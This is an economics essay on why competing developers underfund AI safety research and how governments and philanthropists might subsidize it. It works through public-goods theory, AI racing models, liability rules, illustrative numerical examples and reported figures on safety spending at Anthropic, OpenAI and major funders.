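# Subsidizing AI Safety Research as a Global Public Good

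## What makes safety research a global public good

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. It covers methods for training a model to do what its designers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and techniques for inspecting the inside of a neural network. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work, as do universities, charities and government institutes. Once they publish, anyone can use the results for free. The sponsor therefore pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so economists would expect sponsors to spend too little. The usual argument for governments making up the shortfall with subsidies is that safety research is a global public good.

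Some safety research fits the description of a global public good well, and some hardly fits it. The argument for public money is weaker where the fit is poor, so the terms need careful definition.

### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily keep others from using it. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of watching a meteor shower. One viewer takes nothing from another, and if somebody dims the street lights, the whole neighbourhood sees better. Each resident would rather somebody else dimmed the lights, which is the free-rider problem. Within a country, the state can solve this problem by taxing everyone. The benefits of a global public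 good cross borders, and no world government exists to collect the tax, so supply depends on what countries do voluntarily.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classifies goods by whether people can be excluded from them and whether use depletes them. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and every barrel burned is gone. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but can run out. A satellite network isn't depleted by use, but its operator can exclude people, which makes it a "club good". A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be excluded from its benefits and enjoying them doesn't use them up.

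An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets users make sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims bear psychological and social costs that do not appear in the developer's accounts. The developer has less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

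A spillover is a benefit that research brings to people who did not pay for it. One example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers described the method openly in 2017. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that firms have refined it extensively and still rely on it in their most advanced systems. Every developer that trained a model this way without funding the original experiments received a spillover. Such benefits can be large. Barrett cites an estimate that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a year, almost half of all official development aid at the time.

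Externalities and spillovers both lead to too little safety research, but they have different remedies. A government can address externalities by charging developers for the harm they do to others, and spillovers by paying developers for the benefits others get for free.

### How public each kind of safety work is

Four kinds of work show how far the label stretches. "Alignment" here means getting a model to pursue what its designers intend.

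| Work | Can its owner keep others out? | Does use by one leave less for others? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No | Any developer able to run it, and everyone its systems affect |
| A shared evaluation | In part, by holding back the questions | Somewhat: a test loses value once developers train on it | Developers, regulators and the public |
| A security measure kept in-house | Yes, by secrecy | No | The firm, and everyone whom a theft would have endangered |
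| A filter for one firm's product | Yes | Little, though it may suit no other product | Mainly the firm and its customers |

Only a published method comes close to a pure public good. The researchers and chips needed to produce it are private goods, because a researcher or chip working on one project cannot work on another at the same time.

In-house security measures are hard to classify. A firm that finds a good way to stop thieves from copying its model can keep the knowledge to itself, which by the usual test makes it a club good. But a theft could endanger people on other continents. In their research agenda, Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that patents and trade secrets limit who benefits from a safety measure without limiting who is harmed when it fails. A government might reasonably pay for such a measure without expecting the firm to publish it.

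The case for subsidy is weakest for the product filter. Trout notes that customers can observe much of the day-to-day reliability of AI products. Published benchmarks measure how often models make things up, reviewers complain about bad code, and insurers have begun to cover small and medium accidents. He doubts that there is a significant market failure for ordinary product failures, though he allows exceptions such as data practices that users cannot see. Tuning a known filter for one chatbot is also barely research, since it applies a precaution that others have already developed. He sees a much stronger case for subsidizing exploratory work, where costs come early, breakthroughs are uncertain and rivals can copy the result.

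In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) observes that pure public goods are rare in any field and that impure ones usually suffer from the same free-riding. He also objects to Barrett's counting the protection of human rights as a global public good on the grounds that bystanders suffer in sympathy with victims. By that reasoning, he argues, covering up a massacre might do as well as preventing it, and more cheaply. He would reserve the framework for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial whatever their moral views. A lower chance of human extinction plausibly meets that standard, but a particular company's policy on what its chatbot may discuss does not, even if the company calls it safety work.

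### How contributions add up

Whether a public good gets supplied depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that they are not always simply added together. Suppose three developers put 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety. If protection depends on the sum of their efforts, the world has 9 units of it. If it depends only on the best effort, the world has 5, and if it depends on the weakest, 1. A grant that raises the leading developer's effort from 5 to 7 would increase protection to 11 in the first case and 7 in the second, but leave it at 1 in the third.

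Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works through the incentives with computer security in mind. Each participant *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*) · *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

where *P* is the probability that the system holds and *F* is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of everyone's efforts.

Under the sum rule, a participant stops when another unit of effort would benefit them less than it costs them. The socially best amount of effort is higher because it takes everyone's *v* into account. In Varian's model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Adding more identical participants does not change total effort, although the socially best amount rises with each additional beneficiary. The best-effort rule gives the same result in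 this model, but the two rules produced different results in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free-riding would be greatest under best effort and least under weakest effort, and their experiments confirmed this.

In the weakest-effort case, by contrast, nobody gains by shirking, because whoever does the least makes the system less reliable for everyone, themselves included. If all participants are alike, self-interest can lead them to the socially best level of effort, however many there are. But they may all settle at a low level because each expects the others to. And when participants differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Since a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant participant, Varian finds that weakest-effort systems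 become less reliable as participants join.

Barrett uses polio to illustrate both extremes. Discovering a vaccine was a best-effort problem. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research on both the Salk and the Sabin vaccines, and the whole world has used them since. The benefit to one country exceeded the full cost, so no treaty was necessary. Eradicating polio is a weakest-effort problem, because a single country that harbours the virus can undo the work of all the others.

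Safety research divides in much the same way. Discovering a method resembles best effort, since one team's success is enough if it publishes. Blomquist and colleagues put breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) in this category. They treat jointly developing assessment standards as summed effort. They class basic safeguards and monitoring as weakest effort, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction could create risks for all.

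The analogy is loose in places. Discovery often proceeds through many partial results, so it is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts. A small firm with a feeble model and no safeguards probably endangers nobody, so safety depends on the weakest effort among developers able to cause a catastrophe. But that group can grow, particularly when a developer releases a model for anyone to download and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists among its priorities testing what such models could do after someone deliberately retrains them for harm.

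### Why discovery does not secure adoption

A government could fund a brilliant discovery that does little for safety, because good methods don't always spread by themselves. Smallpox, for example, still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, long after rich countries had eliminated it at home. The programme that eradicated it cost roughly $100 million beyond ordinary disease control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Although Barrett puts its ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1, the programme nearly failed, partly for lack of money.

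In AI, the obstacles to adoption are partly practical. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck in many areas of security may be engineering, deployment, maintenance and organisational uptake, which publication counts do not capture. The other obstacle is cost. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the benefits of preparing for bad outcomes spread across many people, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow a product's uses or maintain standby capacity. Those costs weigh heavily on a developer racing against rivals.

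Grants to the best laboratories do little directly to improve safety at the least careful ones. Varian's model includes the weakest-link case, where the outcome depends on whoever makes the least effort. In that case, a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it, can bring every participant up to the right level of effort, while automatic liability for all damage generally cannot. This suggests using rules to get safety measures adopted and funding to discover them, though the division is not quite that sharp.

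Research that makes a safeguard cheaper to run also lowers the cost for the most reluctant developer, and in the model that cost determines the level of safety for everyone. Research funders can therefore help adoption by favoring methods that such a developer could afford.

### The limits of the label

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called on states to recognise AI safety as a "global public good". Other declarations that year applied the phrase to scientific knowledge about AI or to the capacity to govern it. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that several layers of public goods are involved, but do not recommend particular policies. They accept the core economic argument that markets may under-provide safety, but have four reservations about the label.

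Calling AI safety a global public good may make it everybody's responsibility and so weaken the accountability of the handful of companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Safety requirements may also be unfair to poorer countries if they slow access to a technology whose dangers those countries did little to create. The label might also discourage private spending if companies expect to pay for research and then have to share the results. The paper doesn't measure this effect, so it remains only a plausible risk.

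The fourth reservation, entanglement, matters most for a funder. Some safety work also makes AI more powerful, and some requires AI that is already powerful. RLHF, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful as a product. Blomquist and colleagues think that content monitoring, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms separate cleanly from capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, while alignment research and reliability improvements often do not. Their own examples show how hard the sorting is. They first use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as an example of work that might advance both safety and capabilities, then name it as work that funders could credibly separate from capabilities. They also put evaluation frameworks on both lists. A funder who sorts proposals by the name of the field will evidently make mistakes.

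*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes that an international research project could handle the overlap by publishing its safety-relevant insights and letting member states own or license its commercially valuable innovations. This works to the extent that people can distinguish the safety insights from the commercial innovations.

### Changing the order of arrival

If a project advances both safety and capabilities, a funder can still ask which it advances more. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) called it differential technological development: trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He assumed that people may have little power to stop a feasible technology permanently but can affect when it arrives and what arrives before it.

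*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes low-emission energy as the precedent, where the relative timing of inventions helps to limit climate damage. The approach requires governments to foresee roughly what a technology will do and to alter its timing, both of which are sometimes possible, according to the paper. AI adds a difficulty because AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that they may accelerate safety work less than capability work, because safety is harder to measure. If so, a constant safety budget would buy less and less relative protection.

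A funder must also choose when to pay. Push funding pays for research whatever it finds, as the March of Dimes did for polio, so the funder bears the risk of failure. Pull funding pays only when somebody delivers a specified result, which shifts that risk to researchers, who must trust that the money will come. Barrett describes this problem for vaccines against diseases of poor countries. Companies hesitate to invest because governments find it hard to commit to paying them years later. Pull funding for AI safety has the same problem, and somebody must also define in advance what counts as a safer system.

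A government that wants more safety research has a fixed budget and several instruments. It can give grants, sign contracts, offer tax credits or promise payment for results. It can tax capability research, change the price of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on), or require developers to reserve some compute for safety. It can also pay into a common fund with other countries. These instruments reach different developers and lead to different mixtures of discovery and adoption, so the government has to decide which combination removes the most risk for the money.

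## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

A company that builds advanced AI has some reason to pay for safety research, because in a catastrophe its owners and staff would suffer along with everyone else and the business would lose its value. But three things keep developers' spending below what the rest of the world would want. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Safety findings leak to rivals, who benefit without paying. And a developer that spends time on safety may lose the race to one that doesn't.

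A government can charge developers for harm to outsiders and pay them for findings that others use, but neither remedy does much to reduce the pressure to race. Even if a grant covers the cost of safety work, the developer still loses months to it. A developer that fears losing its lead needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down as well.

### An example with two developers

A small example helps to separate harm to outsiders from leaking findings. It uses invented figures, so only the comparisons between them matter. Two developers are building advanced AI. If neither does any safety research, the catastrophe probability is 10%. If they spend *X* billion dollars on it between them, the probability is

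*R*(*X*) = *d* · [(1 − *f*) + *f* · exp(−*aX*)]

Here *d* is the 10% starting risk, and *f* = 0.5 is the fraction of it that research could remove. The term exp(−*aX*) falls from 1 toward 0 as spending rises, at a rate set by *a* = 0.05 per billion dollars. The first $14bn removes half of the removable risk, and the next $14bn removes half of the removable risk that remains.

A catastrophe would cost each of the two developers $500bn and the world $50tn, including the developers' losses. Both developers can use all the safety research findings, so only their total spending on that research matters. For now, the example leaves out any race between them.

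Anyone with *S* billion dollars at stake values the next billion of research at their stake multiplied by the fall in probability, which is *S* · *d* · *f* · *a* · exp(−*aX*) billion dollars. They stop paying once that value has dropped to one billion, so they want total spending of

*X* = ln(*S* · *d* · *f* · *a*) / *a*

| Who decides | Amount at stake | Value of the first $1bn | Total safety spending | Catastrophe probability |
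|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | $500bn | $1.25bn | $4.5bn | 9.0% |
| Both developers together | $1tn | $2.5bn | $18.3bn | 7.0% |
| The world | $50tn | $125bn | $96.6bn | 5.04% |

The $4.5bn in the top row is the combined total for both developers. Once one of them has spent that much, the other gains nothing by adding to it. Varian described this kind of free-riding for summed effort. Because the two developers have equal stakes, any split of the $4.5bn is stable.

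The gap between $4.5bn and $18.3bn arises because safety findings leak from one developer to the other. A developer acting alone ignores the $500bn that its research protects at its rival. A binding agreement to spend the larger sum would cost the two developers another $13.9bn and reduce their combined expected loss by $20bn, so both could gain.

Counting harm to outsiders raises optimal safety spending from $18.3bn to $96.6bn. The extra $78bn would reduce the world's expected loss by $980bn, but only about $20bn of that saving would go to the developers, so they would not spend it even if they cooperated perfectly.

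In this example, cooperation between the developers achieves about half of the possible risk reduction for 15% of the extra money. These figures depend on the invented curve, and the amount developers would spend acting alone is especially sensitive to it. If research were a fifth less productive, the first billion would be worth only a billion to a developer, and developers acting alone would spend nothing.

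### Harm to outsiders

Each developer in the example counts 1% of the damage a catastrophe would do. The textbook remedy is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. But a company worth $500bn can't pay $50tn, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore gives developers the least incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

Even for smaller disasters, the right amount of liability is not obvious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work it out for a single firm deciding when to release a product that may turn out to be dangerous. The firm ignores some of the harm, but it also ignores the benefit to its customers. Its private decision matches the best one for society when its liability is

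*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to customers for each dollar of profit. If customers gain $3 for every dollar of profit, the firm should be liable for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, since it would bear all of the harm while keeping only part of the benefit. A quarter of the $50tn in the two-developer example would still be $12.5tn, or twenty-five times what a developer has to lose. Public funding of research has the advantage that it does not depend on the developer's ability to pay afterwards.

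### Findings that reach rivals

A developer could keep its safety findings secret, but that would partly defeat their purpose, because the developer would still lose its $500bn if its rival's system caused the catastrophe. It therefore has some reason to publish its findings, but also a reason to leave the research to its rival.

Choi and colleagues study a related kind of free-riding, in which firms learn from each other's product launches. In their model, two firms choose whether to release an AI product now or one period later. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run private tests, which catch some unsafe products and never flag a safe one. Because AI companies build on similar methods, a failure at one firm suggests that the other's product may be unsafe too. When the products are similar and the tests are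 poor, a firm learns most about its own product by watching its rival's launch, so each would like the other to go first. Sometimes neither launches, although their combined profits would be higher if at least one did.

Someone worried about catastrophe may not mind that mistake. Choi and colleagues show that if the potential harm is large enough, and both periods count about equally, society does best when nobody releases in the first period. In that case, free-riding delays launches that ought to wait. But free-riding on safety research is harmful, because research delayed in the hope that a rival will do it may never happen. Choi and colleagues do not model spending on safety research, which they leave to future work.

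### How racing weakens precautions

Choi and colleagues also find the opposite mistake, hasty deployment, which happens when an early release wins a lasting share of the market. To illustrate with their formulas, suppose that a safe product earns $100m per period, an unsafe one costs its maker $100m in liability, and there is a 55% chance that both firms' products are unsafe. Tests are perfect, so firms that wait will learn whether their products are safe. If both firms wait, each expects to earn $22.5m. If one releases early and then keeps 80% of the market, it expects $26m and its rival expects $9m. If both release early, each expects $17.5m. Each firm therefore expects to earn more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and each expects $5m less than if both had waited.

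If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, both firms would wait. At 70%, each would rush only if it expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. They suggest weakening the advantage of being first, for example by supporting openly available models. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation of risky releases may be warranted if governments cannot weaken that advantage enough.

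The idea that racing erodes precautions is older than today's AI industry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

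A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to cause a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams settle at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety when that ratio is above 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, meaning how bad losing to another team is compared with a disaster. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth. Halving the enmity between two teams restores full safety. With enmity back at 1, if each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

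Racing can make people reckless even when they harm only themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which only the player who takes the risk suffers the disaster. Two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. If one player always plays safe and the other never does, the unsafe player earns 121.6 points unless disaster strikes, and the safe player earns 5.4. If these are the only two strategies, unsafe play is the only stable outcome when the unsafe player's chance of disaster is below about 51%. Between 51% and 92%, safe and unsafe play are both stable, so the result depends on what each player expects the other to do. Making developers liable for all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to stop a race with a prize this large.

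In the two-developer example, even a small competitive loss from delay sharply reduces safety spending. Suppose that every $1bn a developer spends on safety delays its work enough to shift $100m of expected winnings to its rival. The billion now costs it $1.1bn. Developers acting alone then spend $2.6bn in total instead of $4.5bn, and the catastrophe probability rises to 9.4%. If the delay shifts $250m, they spend nothing, because the first billion was worth only $1.25bn to the developer spending it. The developers' joint optimum remains $18.3bn, since one developer's lost winnings are the other's gain. The table leaves out this effect, so its figure for private spending is somewhat high.

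*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger would not make everybody careful, at least in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts all players alike. A player faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or a rival does, so the size of that loss does not affect its choice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises over time. Firms have more reason to slow down when the risk is greater, when they are more patient, and when safety progresses faster. The two papers seem to reach different conclusions because they differ on what a firm can achieve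 by holding back. Restraint achieves little if the rival will deploy regardless, but it can make both firms safer if the rival also slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that safety research, besides making each system less dangerous, could make it easier for rivals to slow down together without a government forcing them to. But when risk rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold, rivals may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

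### How much of the danger comes from the prize

These models explain why developers might race, but not how much each cause contributes. The economist Li Gan tries to work that out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). He considers three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Gan holds safety research at 5% of compute, so his main results concern speed, not safety spending.

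When developers slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at each dangerous level. If the added knowledge lowers the danger more than the extra time raises it, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. Gan calls this reduction the value of a month and measures it in percent, where 1% means that the cumulative hazard falls by 0.01. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month reaches a certain minimum, which Gan calls the developer's hurdle.

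The hurdle follows from comparing what one developer gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes sooner. It also gains *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from a better chance at the prize, where *N* is the number of developers, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and *κ* is how strongly a head start affects the odds. Against this, each developer's research accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. Setting the gain equal to the added hazard and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

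*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

A rule that slows every developer equally has a hurdle of *r*, because no developer gains on another. With Gan's figures (three developers, *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the hurdle is 8.3% a month when developers race, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the hazard to the other developers, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

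| Situation | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| They ignore most of the hazard, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds them all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, developers' failure to count all the hazard they create. Moving from the race to the common rule removes both causes and reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If developers first start counting all their hazard, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%. The shares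 differ because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard will take three times as much risk for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. A government able to remove only one cause would do better to remove the contest, but removing either would greatly reduce the danger.

All of this is one author's scenario, not an estimate of the real industry. Gan does not observe how much a head start is worth, so he assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and picks the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output himself.

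The result depends most on the assumed level of danger. With a 25% catastrophe probability at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, for an average of 44%. Below about 12%, Gan's method no longer works, because discounting and the hazard developers ignore would be enough to push them past the assumed speed. He notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though the survey question was broader. Anyone who accepts estimates that low cannot use this model to argue that the prize is the main cause of the race.

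His common rule maximizes the developers' combined payoff, so it corresponds to the middle row of the two-developer table. It is not the best outcome for the world because it leaves out everyone else's losses, which are a reason for still more caution.

Gan also finds that if one developer alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, barely a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. For similar reasons, Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, would slow the race. It calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit companies' speed. When he requires all developers to do more safety research, they race faster, which undoes part of the benefit.

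In Gan's main calculation, each developer races harder when there are more developers. Two developers devote 11% of their compute to capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four devote 95% and face an 81% probability. In a 2026 paper that Gan cites, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that splitting the industry among more developers shifts resources toward speed.

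Leaks discourage safety research, but when the findings concern capabilities, they discourage racing instead. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the common-rule pace. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

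### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety if customers notice accidents and bear the harm from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's model, the agencies all buy access to the same provider's AI, and each can pay for its own further safety training.

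Tsoy finds that such companies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profits. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors, so each tries to outdo the others. But more competition isn't always better for safety, because it also reduces the profits companies use to pay for training.

The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. In the basic model, it bears none of the cost of accidents, but it can charge more for a safer product. Its customers keep part of the gain when they bargain over the price, so the provider may invest too little. The customers might all benefit from paying it to invest more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for an improvement that its competitors will also get.

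Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic language or bad advice, which become rarer as developers add training data, and leaves out catastrophic risk. This fits Trout's view that the market failure is small for ordinary product failures. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer embarrassing errors, but it has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, since almost all of that benefit would go to other people.

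Subsidies in this market can also fail to improve safety if they go to the wrong developer. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they do less of it when the provider improves its model, and the final product is no safer than before. Subsidizing the provider then saves the agencies money without preventing any accidents, whereas subsidizing the agencies does make the product safer. A subsidy to the provider improves safety only once the provider's own training is so good that the agencies no longer add any.

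## Measuring what is already spent

A subsidy sometimes only replaces money that a company would have spent on safety anyway. The government cannot tell from its own accounts whether the subsidy paid for anything new. To find out, it needs a baseline that records how much each funder was spending on safety before the subsidy and how fast that spending was growing, using a definition of safety spending that stays fixed afterwards.

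In the two-developer example, the developers spend a total of $4.5bn without a subsidy. Suppose a government gives them $2bn and total spending rises to $5.5bn. Only $1bn of the research is new, but a government that never recorded the $4.5bn could easily credit its grant with the full $2bn. Relabeling causes a similar error. If a developer starts calling $1bn of its existing spending on product filters "safety research", reported spending also rises to $5.5bn, but the catastrophe probability stays at 9.0%.

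### What counts as safety spending

In a company's accounts, safety research is often hard to separate from the use of known precautions. Inventing a test for a dangerous ability is research, but running the same test before every release is closer to quality control. Interpretability usually counts as safety research, even though some of it also helps improve capabilities. Security work can include both research on new ways to protect a model from theft and routine measures such as guards and passwords.

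Suppose one of the two developers has the following accounts (the figures are invented).

| Item | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries for alignment and interpretability research | $0.45bn | $0.45bn |
| Compute for that research | $1.50bn | $1.95bn |
| Salaries and compute for inventing new evaluations | $0.30bn | $2.25bn |
| Routine testing and security against theft | $0.90bn | $3.15bn |
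| Product filters and monitoring for abuse | $1.85bn | $5.00bn |

This developer could truthfully report anything from $0.45bn to $5bn, depending on what it counted. The example's risk formula should use $2.25bn. Most of the difference between that and the lowest figure is spending on compute, which a survey of salaries would miss.

Some safety costs, such as sales lost when a release is delayed, never appear as spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports having delayed releases so that its safety measures could keep pace.

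### What developers disclose

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to publishing a figure for safety research. In September 2026 it announced that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one sample week in July. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Gan adds that the 6% figure is based on best-effort labels. The company released the numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

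Turning a percentage into dollars requires a total, and some of the figures needed are now public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware breaks down the company's compute spending in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* as follows.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
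|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

Gan finds from the same filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, compared with at least 62% in 2025. The 73% includes compute for people who use Claude for free. Without that compute, the share falls to 66%, which still includes safety research and the company's everyday use of its own models.

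The difference affects Gan's conclusion. In his main scenario, once capability research takes more than 64% of total compute, extra compute for safety should come from that research, whatever customers could do with the compute it later frees. A share of 73% is well above that threshold, but 66% is only just above it, and subtracting internal use and safety work could bring the lower figure under 64%. Gan concedes that he can't rule this out.

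How much money goes to safety remains unclear. The draft prospectus that Wang and Soni (2026) describe in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* gave no figure for safety research and called the returns on it uncertain. Assuming the week in July was typical, safety compute cost roughly $360m in six months if all of the $5.93bn went to AI research, or roughly $180m if only half did. Salaries would add to this, but the filing's headcount of about 5,300, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doesn't help much without knowing how many of those people work on safety.

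Even Anthropic may not have better numbers. It runs its compute as one pool and, in a passage Gan quotes, plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

A funder needs to know both the dollar amount and the percentage that a company spends on safety, because either figure alone is misleading when spending grows rapidly. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39bn to $5.56bn in the year to June 2026. If safety had received a constant 6% of that, its budget would have quadrupled without the company giving safety any higher priority.

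Less is public about OpenAI. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Journalists have obtained its audited accounts for 2025, which Cape Fear Advisors discuss in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's costs were $34bn, and nearly half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These payments don't show what research the compute was used for.

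Outsiders have tried two ways around the lack of accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use, including chips they rent. The estimate covers research, training and inference (running a finished model for users). A funder can check a developer's claims against this independent total, but would still need the developer to report the share used for safety.

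The other approach is to count publications. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected the titles of developers' publications and used a language model to classify each as safety, capabilities or something else. The results are hard to compare between companies because the titles came from different kinds of sources, and an index of papers is a fuller record than the posts a company chooses for its website. The method also gives a week's work by one person the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips for months.

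### Philanthropic money and the $100 million estimate

Philanthropic funders publish more about their spending. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and its projections for 2026. These are the five largest by projected 2026 giving.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m | $1bn | 2025 covers public grants only |
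| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 2026 is the first half of the year, doubled; most is other donors' money that Longview directs |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess, given $130m of grants so far and plans to give $1bn across all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 comes from a job advertisement |
| SFF, which the investor Jaan Tallinn funds | $35m | $30m | 2026 is the middle of a planned range |

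Including the smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. Some grants appear twice because a few of these organizations fund one another, but the bulletin's compiler doesn't expect that to change the overall picture.

A bigger problem for a baseline is that much of this money doesn't pay for research. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI development, and the OpenAI Foundation's program extends to biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Spending on these causes, however worthwhile, doesn't belong in a total for safety research.

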